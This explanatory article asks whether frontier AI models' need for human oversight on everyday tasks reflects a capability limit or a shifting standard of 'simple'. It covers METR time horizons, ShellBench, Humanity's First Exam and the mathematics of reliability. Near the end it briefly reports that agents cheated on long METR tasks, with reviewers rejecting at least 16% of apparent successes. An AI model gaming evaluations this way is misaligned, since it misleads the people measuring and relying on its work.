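# Why frontier AI models still need human oversight on simple tasks: a limit on capability or a moving standard of "simple"

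## The question and the two readings of the evidence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. In late 2026 the group includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. People use them to write software, sift documents and plan purchases, and increasingly let them act directly in e-mail, calendars and web pages. The models' best results are now in research mathematics. Yet people still check, correct or finish much of the ordinary work they hand over, and observers disagree about why. Some see a real limit on what the technology can do. Others think the models keep improving and that "simple" now means something harder than it did a year ago.

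Both the strength and the weakness showed in November 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that work with the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 24 November the OpenClaw Foundation published ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday tasks. Agents running the leading models failed to complete about four in ten of them, according to Rubio-Licht's *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026). *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading models also go wrong when a user asks for the colour of the third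 letter of each word in a neon sign.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the essayist Scott Alexander have argued in open letters over a related question, whether AI will come to exceed human intelligence. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". Alexander quotes this passage in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and replies that Pinker seems to have thought further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, while the models kept improving. Their arguments also apply to simple tasks. Pinker's is a reason to expect that some gaps in AI's abilities will last, while Alexander's is a reason to be wary of claims that the latest gap is one of them.

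### Agents, harnesses and the people around them

On its own, a model takes in text or images and returns an answer. It becomes an agent when it uses tools over many steps to reach a goal, such as opening a mailbox, comparing an invoice with a spreadsheet and drafting a payment. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and controls which files it can open and which actions it can take. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A score on an agent benchmark measures the combined performance of the model and its harness.

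Some writers define "agent" more strictly. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025) describes the full idea as a system that operates independently in the real world and flexibly pursues long-term goals. By that definition, agentic AI seemed farther off in August 2025 than it had sixteen months earlier, although the essay acknowledges that coding agents could already handle moderately sized software tasks. Models from the same year could therefore count as agents or fall well short, depending on the definition.

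Human oversight is any human work that an AI's task still needs. That is wider than the usual sense of watching over a machine, and the work takes five forms:

- specifying, which means saying what the task is and what would count as a good result;
- approving, which means giving permission before a step takes effect, such as a payment;
- checking, which means inspecting the result for errors;
- correcting, which means repairing the errors;
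- finishing, which means doing the part that the model left undone.

A single errand can involve several of these. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian account of a CNBC report, describes a customer of Dazzle, a company that sells a personal AI assistant and employs people behind it. The customer wanted a roof replaced, a broken window repaired and a glass table top bought. The assistant mixed up the types of glass and began working out whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker who was checking the job noticed the mistake, took over, corrected it and finished the job.

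These forms of oversight differ as evidence about ability. Having to correct or finish a model's work suggests that it failed, at least if the task was clear to begin with. Checking does not, because a person may have to inspect correct work to know that it is correct. Someone also has to specify the task, however good the model is. The Riemann proof needed oversight too. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the work towards an approach that looked promising, and Claude then carried it into mathematics he had not fully mastered. Nobody yet fully understands the argument, and people trust it because software can check each step of a proof written in Lean, whereas no comparable check exists for a roofer's quote.

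### Three kinds of limit that people call a ceiling

A claim that AI has reached a limit on everyday work may be about the technology, the current models or the software around them.

A capability ceiling, in the strict sense, is a level of performance on a fixed set of tasks that successive models fail to pass. Testing one generation of models therefore can't establish that a ceiling exists. Most critics make a weaker claim. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models do far worse on real work inside AI companies than forecasts built on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. He disputes how fast models are improving but assumes that they will continue to improve. Even companies that sell human help alongside AI hedge on whether such a ceiling exists. Meghan Joyce, who runs one called Duckbill, told CNBC that people still do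 better than AI on tasks that need judgement about the real world, and Vesti.bg reports that such companies present combining people and software as a practical answer while the technology develops.

A current limit is whatever today's best models cannot do, and the history of agents shows how easily it can be mistaken for a permanent one. Shortly after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards built AutoGPT, a program that took a goal and repeatedly asked the model what to do next. According to Second Thoughts, it got stuck in loops, lost track of what it was doing and managed only the most straightforward tasks. By October 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46% of its two- to four-hour research assignments without human help, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The figure is the company's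 own, and more than half of the assignments still needed a person. Still, AutoGPT's failures showed the limits of 2023's systems, not of agents in general.

A harness limit comes from the software or access a model has, and it shows when performance changes while the model stays the same. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a small experiment in which a model controlling robotic arms had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 after researchers changed the controls. Software can matter in office work too. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives one Meta model a score of 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another on the same benchmark. Access can also be a matter of permission. The assistant company Wajo pays people to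 make telephone calls and to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated systems out. A more intelligent model doesn't change the fact that the site's owner wants a human there.

Pinker's argument that some knowledge comes only from observation applies to a model that cannot look or ask, but it applies less to one with a camera, a telephone line or a user who answers questions. The remaining obstacle would be a limit on how well the model uses what it observes, and researchers could detect that limit only by comparing models with the same access.

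Researchers also use "ceiling" for the top of a model's range. Kelly and colleagues call the best a model can do over several attempts its "capability ceiling", and contrast it with a "reliability floor", the level it reaches every time. Their ceiling is high and rises with each generation, so in their work the phrase does not mean that progress has stopped.

### Two ways for the standard to shift

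The other reading, that the standard of "simple" is moving, could also mean either that people have come to call harder tasks simple or that they demand better results on the same tasks.

The first change follows almost automatically from progress. The evaluation organisation METR measures models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for the latter. When a model can manage a few minutes of work, users bring it small jobs and complain when it botches them. As it becomes able to do more, they bring bigger ones. OpenAI's recent test of everyday tasks, described in HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores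 higher on new everyday task benchmark*, includes finding a kindergarten after a move and managing volunteers who are preparing for a flood. Ordinary people face these tasks, but an experienced person would need some hours for either.

Test-makers can produce the same effect deliberately. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* announces the exam alongside a public competition for everyday questions "that today's models still get wrong". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but such a collection will contain failures however good the models become, because it excludes any question that every model answers correctly.

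The second change keeps the task the same but makes the criterion for success stricter. A user who asks an assistant to sort receipts may be content with a mostly correct draft if she plans to check it anyway. Once she wants to stop checking, she needs the draft to be right every time, and she needs the assistant not to send the receipts to the wrong person. ShellBench applies a similarly strict criterion by counting only the tasks that an agent completes in all three of three identical runs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, did so on fewer than half of the tasks, as UA.News reports. A person who says "it still can't do my receipts" may mean that the draft is bad, which implies that the model lacks the skill, or only that she can't yet use the draft without checking it.

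Neither change is necessarily unfair. Someone who delegates a task instead of asking for help with it has a good reason to ask more of the model. Some critics are no doubt "moving the goalposts" in the usual sense, raising the standard to avoid admitting that a model met it.

### What each reading predicts

Researchers could test the two readings by running each new generation of models on the same everyday tasks, with the same scoring rule and the same harness (the software around the model). If capability has a lasting ceiling, scores will level off and stay level across generations. If the standard is moving, scores will rise while complaints and hours of supervision stay roughly constant, because people have moved on to harder work or want fewer errors. The harness has to stay fixed in this comparison because a limit in the harness would show up only in a separate test that changes the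 harness and keeps the model.

A plateau in test scores is evidence of a limit in the models only if it lies well below the highest score the test allows. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, since 2024. But Lee points out that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score above 93% without cheating. Researchers call this saturation: scores stopped rising because they had reached the test's maximum, not because the models had reached a limit.

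Rising scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% on OpenAI's everyday test, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80%, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI was grading its own products on its own test, but the upward trend is clear enough to count against a ceiling near 50%. The scores don't rule out a higher ceiling, such as 85%, or show that anyone's standard of "simple" has moved. If an assistant fails one task in five by the original criterion, users have reason to check its work even if their idea of "simple" hasn't changed.

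Between March and October 2026, the share of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research assignments that agents completed unaided doubled from 23% to 46%. TechRadar reports that the agents still often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix. A 46% success rate is enough to explain that oversight, although a moving standard would also produce rising success alongside continued oversight. The assignments also come from real work, so agents attempted different ones in March and October, and the comparison controls for little besides task length. The case for a moving standard would be much stronger if people kept complaining about tasks that the models now pass nearly every time by last year's criterion.

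The two readings conflict only if "simple tasks" are treated as a single category. An average score across many tasks can rise while the score on one of them stays at zero. In the simulated-robot benchmark that Laurente-Ticong covers, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, yet none of the nine models tested got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. This does not establish a lasting limit, since the two Astra models are less than three months apart and the fault may lie partly in the robot's controls, which each model had to use. But someone who needs laundry done and someone reading the average score could draw opposite conclusions from the same test. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a position that allows for this unevenness, which he calls responsible AI scepticism. People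 who hold it accept that capabilities are advancing rapidly and do not predict that progress will hit a wall, but they expect the results to be more uneven and slower to arrive than enthusiasts think. They can believe both that standards have risen for drafting e-mails and that a persistent limit remains in, say, interpreting a cluttered picture.

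## What makes a task simple

People may call a task simple because it is quick, needs little training, has few steps, comes with nearly complete instructions, or produces a result that anyone can check. A task can have any one of these properties without the others. Drafting an e-mail and making sense of a cluttered picture both seem simple, but the e-mail takes a few minutes and some schooling, while the picture takes only a glance and no schooling. The complaint that a model "can't even do something simple" can therefore describe very different failures.

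### Five measures that come apart

The time a person takes is the easiest of these properties to measure, and METR based its best-known test on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists example tasks of different lengths. Picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names took people 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took one minute, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

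Ranking the same tasks by how much training a person needs gives a different order. The three-second question would make little sense to someone who has never programmed. Most people outside the field could not fix the input files of a molecular simulation, a nine-minute task in the same collection. Making coffee takes about as long, and nearly any adult can do it. Yet Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), put the coffee-making time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, at only about two minutes. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, here half the time.

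The number of steps matters less than whether each step depends on the ones before it. Choosing the shell script is a single step. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems take many steps, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system counts as one long task, because each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

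A one-step question can be hard because of what it leaves unsaid. Gurevich and Blass (2024), in *On logic and generative AI*, gave Google's Gemini a riddle in April 2024: if someone puts two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space, how many are there a month later? Gemini answered five. The riddle doesn't mention that animals die, breed and eat one another, because people already know this. Kwa and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a data task that asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one attempt, GPT-4o looked for the tallest building completed that year. The newer o1-preview read the building question correctly, and Gemini's answers had improved somewhat by early May.

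Tasks also differ in how easily their results can be checked. Software can instantly check a sum, or whether a program passes a fixed test. A person can judge a philosophical argument in perhaps a few minutes without any equipment, but no program can check that judgment. In METR's tests of November 2026, models graded such arguments less well than people did. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article links both results to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method has improved coding and mathematics because software can check the results, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined.

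### Moravec's paradox

People tend to judge a task's simplicity by the effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to what a machine can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage quoted at length by Gurevich and Blass. In the early 1970s, reasoning programs were doing much better than robots, and Moravec suspected that some of the programs' creators thought roboticists were less intelligent. As demonstrations accumulated, he came to think that the problems themselves differed in difficulty. Getting a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers was comparatively easy, while giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible".

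The paradox also applies in reverse, since people make mistakes on tasks that machines do perfectly. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) reports that a large minority of people who can correctly define an even number still classify numbers such as 798 as odd. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the opposite belief, that easy things are easy and hard things are hard, a fallacy that has influenced thinking about AI since the field began.

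Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution. For about a billion years, animals that could quickly turn inconclusive perceptions into a correct action tended to win the competition for food, space and mates. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain inherited that ability. He put the age of abstract thought at perhaps less than 100,000 years and thought that people had not yet mastered it. People therefore see and walk so well that they overlook how hard both are, while the effort of reasoning makes it seem harder than it is. A machine inherits none of these skills, so its engineer has to supply them all.

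The student in Gurevich and Blass's dialogue doubts one part of this explanation, that slow, deliberate thinking is easy in itself. Moravec's examples, checkers and intelligence tests, come from the part of abstract thought that computers had already mastered. Calculators did sums decades before any machine produced a research-level proof, although arithmetic and proof are both abstract thought and equally recent in evolutionary terms. The evolutionary age of a skill may help explain why people underrate perception, but we can't use it to rank reasoning tasks by their difficulty for a machine.

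The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Gurevich and Blass also quote, based the argument on experience. He estimated that a large language model learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much, reach a child's visual cortex in its first four years. Raw bytes are a crude measure, since much of what a child sees is repetitive. But if missing experience is the cause, training on video and physical action should narrow the gap.

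Moravec expected the lag to narrow. In 1991, in *The Universal Robot*, he compared the best computer-controlled robots to the simpler invertebrates and predicted that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like senses and movement possible. His paradox is a reason to expect machines to lag in perception and movement, but not to expect the lag to be permanent. It also covers only some of the everyday failures people report. It fits misreading the colours of a neon sign or failing to load a washing machine, but not mixing up a customer's orders for glass, because keeping track of an order is not an ancient skill.

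Kwa reports that METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks, partly because of poor perception. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), notes that models fail some spatial and physical puzzles that people solve quickly, but quickly finish some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

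### From human time to a time horizon

Despite these exceptions, the time a task takes a human is a good predictor of a model's success in software work. METR's measure, the time horizon, depends on this. METR produces it in five steps.

1. It assembles tasks that software can mark as passed or failed. The January 2026 version has 228 of them, ranging from about a second of human work to about 30 hours.
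2. It times skilled people on the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.
3. It runs the model on every task, typically six to eight times, and records the share of successes.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so that going from 1 minute to 10 covers the same distance as going from 10 to 100.
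5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

Alexander Barry, in a technical note for METR (2026), gives the formula with logarithms. Without them it becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t = h, p = 1/2. The predicted chance of success is 80% when t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

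Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1. Its 80% horizon is 60 × 1/4, or 15 minutes, and the formula gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 60 minutes | even | 50% |
| 5 hours | 1 to 5 | 17% |

With a steeper curve, β = 2, the 50% horizon would stay at an hour but the 80% horizon would rise to 30 minutes. The table also reflects the formula's built-in assumption that equal multiples of human time are always equal steps in difficulty. In the table, going from 3 minutes to 30 divides the odds of success by ten, and so does going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

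The result measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, though it is easy to misread as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are also uncertain. METR acknowledged when it released the January 2026 suite that testers had measured only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the other 26 lengths are estimates. It has since published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

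Under this method, failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. The fitted curve allows almost no chance of failure on very short tasks. When a model does fail a few of them, the curve can account for the failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Barry tested this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A long 50% horizon is therefore compatible with occasional failures on short tasks.

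### Newcomers and people who know the project

A measure based on human time depends on who is timed. METR's testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended a university ranked in the world's top hundred. METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than other testers. But they are unfamiliar with each task when they start, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project.

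Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took to make a handful of real repairs to METR's own software. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the four repairs for which they had both times, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. Four repairs are too few to establish the ratio, but a second comparison also suggests that newcomers are slower. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming faults, labels some as fixable in under 15 minutes by an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave four of these to newcomers, who took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

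Kwa and colleagues ran three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on the same repairs. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would have predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The maintainers' simplest job, writing short comments across ten Python files, took them less than five minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed in all 30 attempts. Fixing a crash caused by a missing file path also took a maintainer five minutes, but reviewers gave o1's work on that job an average score of 0.875 out of 1.

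The contractors and the models were slow or unsuccessful for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools the project used. The models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase.

People who complain about everyday failures usually judge a task by how long it would take someone who already knows the job. When an office worker says that an AI assistant failed a five-minute job, she means that it would take her five minutes. She knows where the files are, which supplier changed its name and how her manager likes the figures set out. A capable temp might need an hour on the first morning. The worker's complaint may be fair, since she wanted the job done, but the failure doesn't show that the model falls short on what METR would call a five-minute task.

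### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they let the line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time bend to fit the results instead of forcing it to be straight, as long as it never sloped downwards.

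Nguyen and Fithian based their main model on item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. They used it to estimate how hard each task is from which AI models pass it, and how able each AI model is from which tasks it passes. They then plotted each task's difficulty for AI models against the time it takes people. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI model. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps appear equal on METR's plot.

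To check that the bend was not an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a curve fitted to the other four. The curves did better than a straight-line version of METR's method on all twelve of their accuracy measures. For most individual models the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the curve comes from the models taken together.

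Part of the explanation may be that the recorded times include more than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A twelve-minute task may therefore contain as little as three minutes of work. The timings are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so a task recorded at ten minutes could easily have a true length of four or twenty-five. This noise affects tasks of every length, so it can't by itself explain a flat stretch in one place. Reading instructions takes up the largest share of time on short tasks, which makes it the likelier cause, though nobody has shown that it is.

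The finding matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes, and little for the strongest models, for which the straight and bent curves almost coincide. Models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes differed little in their chance of success at any task length, though METR's plot shows nearly a fourfold gain between them. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and when they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the points fell almost exactly on METR's trend. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that human times are comparable across tasks, which other critics doubt.

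The flat stretch makes failure on a ten-minute task weaker evidence about how capable a model is, because ten minutes lies in the middle of it, where human time is least useful for predicting difficulty for a model. A model can fail one ten-minute task and pass a twenty-five-minute one, since the two lengths imply almost the same difficulty. The failure also doesn't show that the model is far from passing. If many tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, a modest improvement can bring a large share of them within reach.

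Failure at a short task may still reveal something about that task. METR's formula gives all tasks that take humans the same amount of time the same chance of success. In February 2026, Jonas Moss objected in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the formula leaves out how much such tasks vary in difficulty. Results from repeated attempts support his objection. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task several times, 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures. If each attempt had been an independent draw at the success rate set by the task's length, only about 60% would have been.

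When a model that handles most hour-long software tasks repeatedly fails at a ten-minute job, the failure suggests a difficulty other than length. The job may depend on reading a picture, on an unwritten convention, or on a result the model can't check. A user can test whether an unwritten convention is the cause by adding it to the instructions and running the task again. If the model then succeeds each time, it lacked information. If it still fails, something else is the cause, and measuring more carefully how long the job takes a person won't identify it.

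## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Nobody can tell from a single pass or fail how a model will do on its next attempt at the same task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how servers do arithmetic can change an agent's behaviour, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An assistant may therefore sort a batch of receipts correctly on Monday and get the same batch wrong on Tuesday. How much its user has to check depends on how often this happens and whether the errors can occur in any of her tasks or recur in the same few.

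### Counting the best attempt or counting them all

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two scores. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Kelly and colleagues trace pass^k to 2024 work by Yao and colleagues. ShellBench's count of tasks completed in all three runs is a pass^3 score.

Both are easy to calculate if every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

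pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of k successes in a row is:

pass^k = p^k

| Success rate per attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | about 0.0001% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 12.2% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 99.9% | nearly 100% | 99.6% | 98.0% |

A model that is right 90% of the time scores almost 100% on pass@4, which counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, but it gets all four right only about two-thirds of the time. To have a 99% chance of ten correct results in a row, a model must be right 99.9% of the time.

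The same calculation applies to the steps within one task if every step must succeed and no mistake is corrected. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of a task with twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, where all twenty succeed only 36% of the time. An agent that notices and fixes its own errors will do better.

Pass@k is the more useful score when something can pick out the successful attempt. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 5% of its attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one, and software such as Lean can identify it. An assistant asked to order a glass table top gets only one attempt, and no program can certify that it ordered the right one. A model with a 5% success rate at both tasks would therefore seem much better at proofs than at errands. This could partly explain why models do well in mathematics but make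 everyday mistakes, whatever their underlying skill at each.

### When failures cluster on particular tasks

The formulas above give every task the same chance of success, but METR's results for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, show that the chance can vary widely between tasks. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an independent 50% chance of success in each of METR's usual six runs, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

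To see what difference this makes, suppose that GPT-5's chance was exactly 50% on each task in the mixed third. Its average success rate would then be 50%, the same as for an imaginary model that in effect tosses a coin on every task. Their scores diverge as soon as the attempts are repeated:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k, coin toss | pass@k, GPT-5's pattern | pass^k, coin toss | pass^k, GPT-5's pattern |
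|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% | 6% | 35% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% | 2% | 34% |

With GPT-5's pattern, pass@k never rises above two thirds and pass^k never falls below one third, however large k is. In general, for a given average success rate, the more unevenly a model's successes are spread across tasks, the higher its pass^k and the lower its pass@k.

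Random and clustered failures need different supervision. If failures are random, a user has to inspect every result that matters, because last week's success doesn't make this week's more likely. But running the task again helps. Three independent runs, each with a 90% chance of being correct, produce a correct majority 97% of the time, and any disagreement between them shows the user which results to check.

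If failures cluster, a second run tends to repeat the first run's mistake, and three matching answers may all be wrong. A model that always fails on one task in ten is still right only 90% of the time after a majority vote. The user is better off finding out which tasks the model fails, doing those herself and checking the others less. Keeping a record helps because, with GPT-5's pattern, a model that has passed a task once has an 83% chance of passing it again, and one that has passed four times in a row has a 97% chance. For the coin-tossing model, the chance stays at 50% whatever its record.

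A record of past success is only useful if the next task is the same. A model may fail on invoices from a new supplier, or on a familiar request worded differently. So people who have watched an assistant succeed twenty times still have some reason to check the next result if anything about the job has changed.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord's half-life model is the simplest account of how success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that for each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need, an agent runs the same small risk of a mistake from which it can't recover. The chance that the agent is still on course then halves over every equal stretch of the task, much as half of a radioactive substance decays in each half-life. If h is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

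p = 2^(−t/h)

When t = h, the chance is 50%, so the half-life is the same thing as the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, which gives:

t = h × ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32 × h

An agent with a half-life of ten hours should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 3 hours 13 minutes, 90% of the time on tasks that take about an hour and a half, and 99% of the time on tasks that take just under nine minutes.

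METR's estimates fall faster than Ord's model predicts. Metavert lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, and the last two columns of the table below compare them with the model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% | 95 minutes |
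| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% | 232 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 23% | 124 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 16% | 110 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 minutes | 18% | 336 minutes |

For most of these models, the difference could be noise. METR's 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80% horizon runs from 52 to 159 minutes, which includes the predicted 124. But all six estimates fall below the prediction. This is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would provide, because METR gave the models the same tasks, but it still makes chance an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

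The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if Ord's model held for every task, the average success rate could still fall faster at first than the model predicts. Imagine an agent with a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Overall, it succeeds half the time at a length of about 3 hours and 80% of the time at about 40 minutes, which is 22% as long. The average falls quickly at first because the agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, then more slowly because it still succeeds at many of the long, easy ones. GPT-5's results were similarly uneven across tasks within a narrow range of lengths.

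Some of the gap comes from METR's method, which gives heavy weight to failures on very short tasks. When Barry changed those failures to passes in the data for Claude Opus 4.6, the shorter horizon went from about 10% of the longer one to more than 20%. Cheating may distort the results on long tasks. Metavert, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

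The choice of curve makes a large difference at the levels of reliability where people might stop checking. For Claude Opus 4.6, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's formula, extended to the same level, gives about 20 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

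The 80% horizon has been growing too, so a short one isn't evidence of a ceiling. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at higher levels. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. Five months later, METR put the early Mythos Preview at about three hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same, people will be able to hand over increasingly long tasks at any given level of reliability, but the tasks a model completes only sometimes will grow longer at the same pace.

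### Humanity's First Exam

METR's tasks are technical, and the ones near a frontier model's horizon take hours. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam, which Google released on 24 November 2026, to measure reliability on questions people can answer in a moment. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers began with posts on X and Reddit in which users had shared elementary mistakes by new models. They expanded these into 500 trial questions, sorted those into 23 skills, and then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to test only one skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. Reviewers also had to agree that the question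 was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that failure by a frontier model would look absurd. In total, 321 questions met these conditions.

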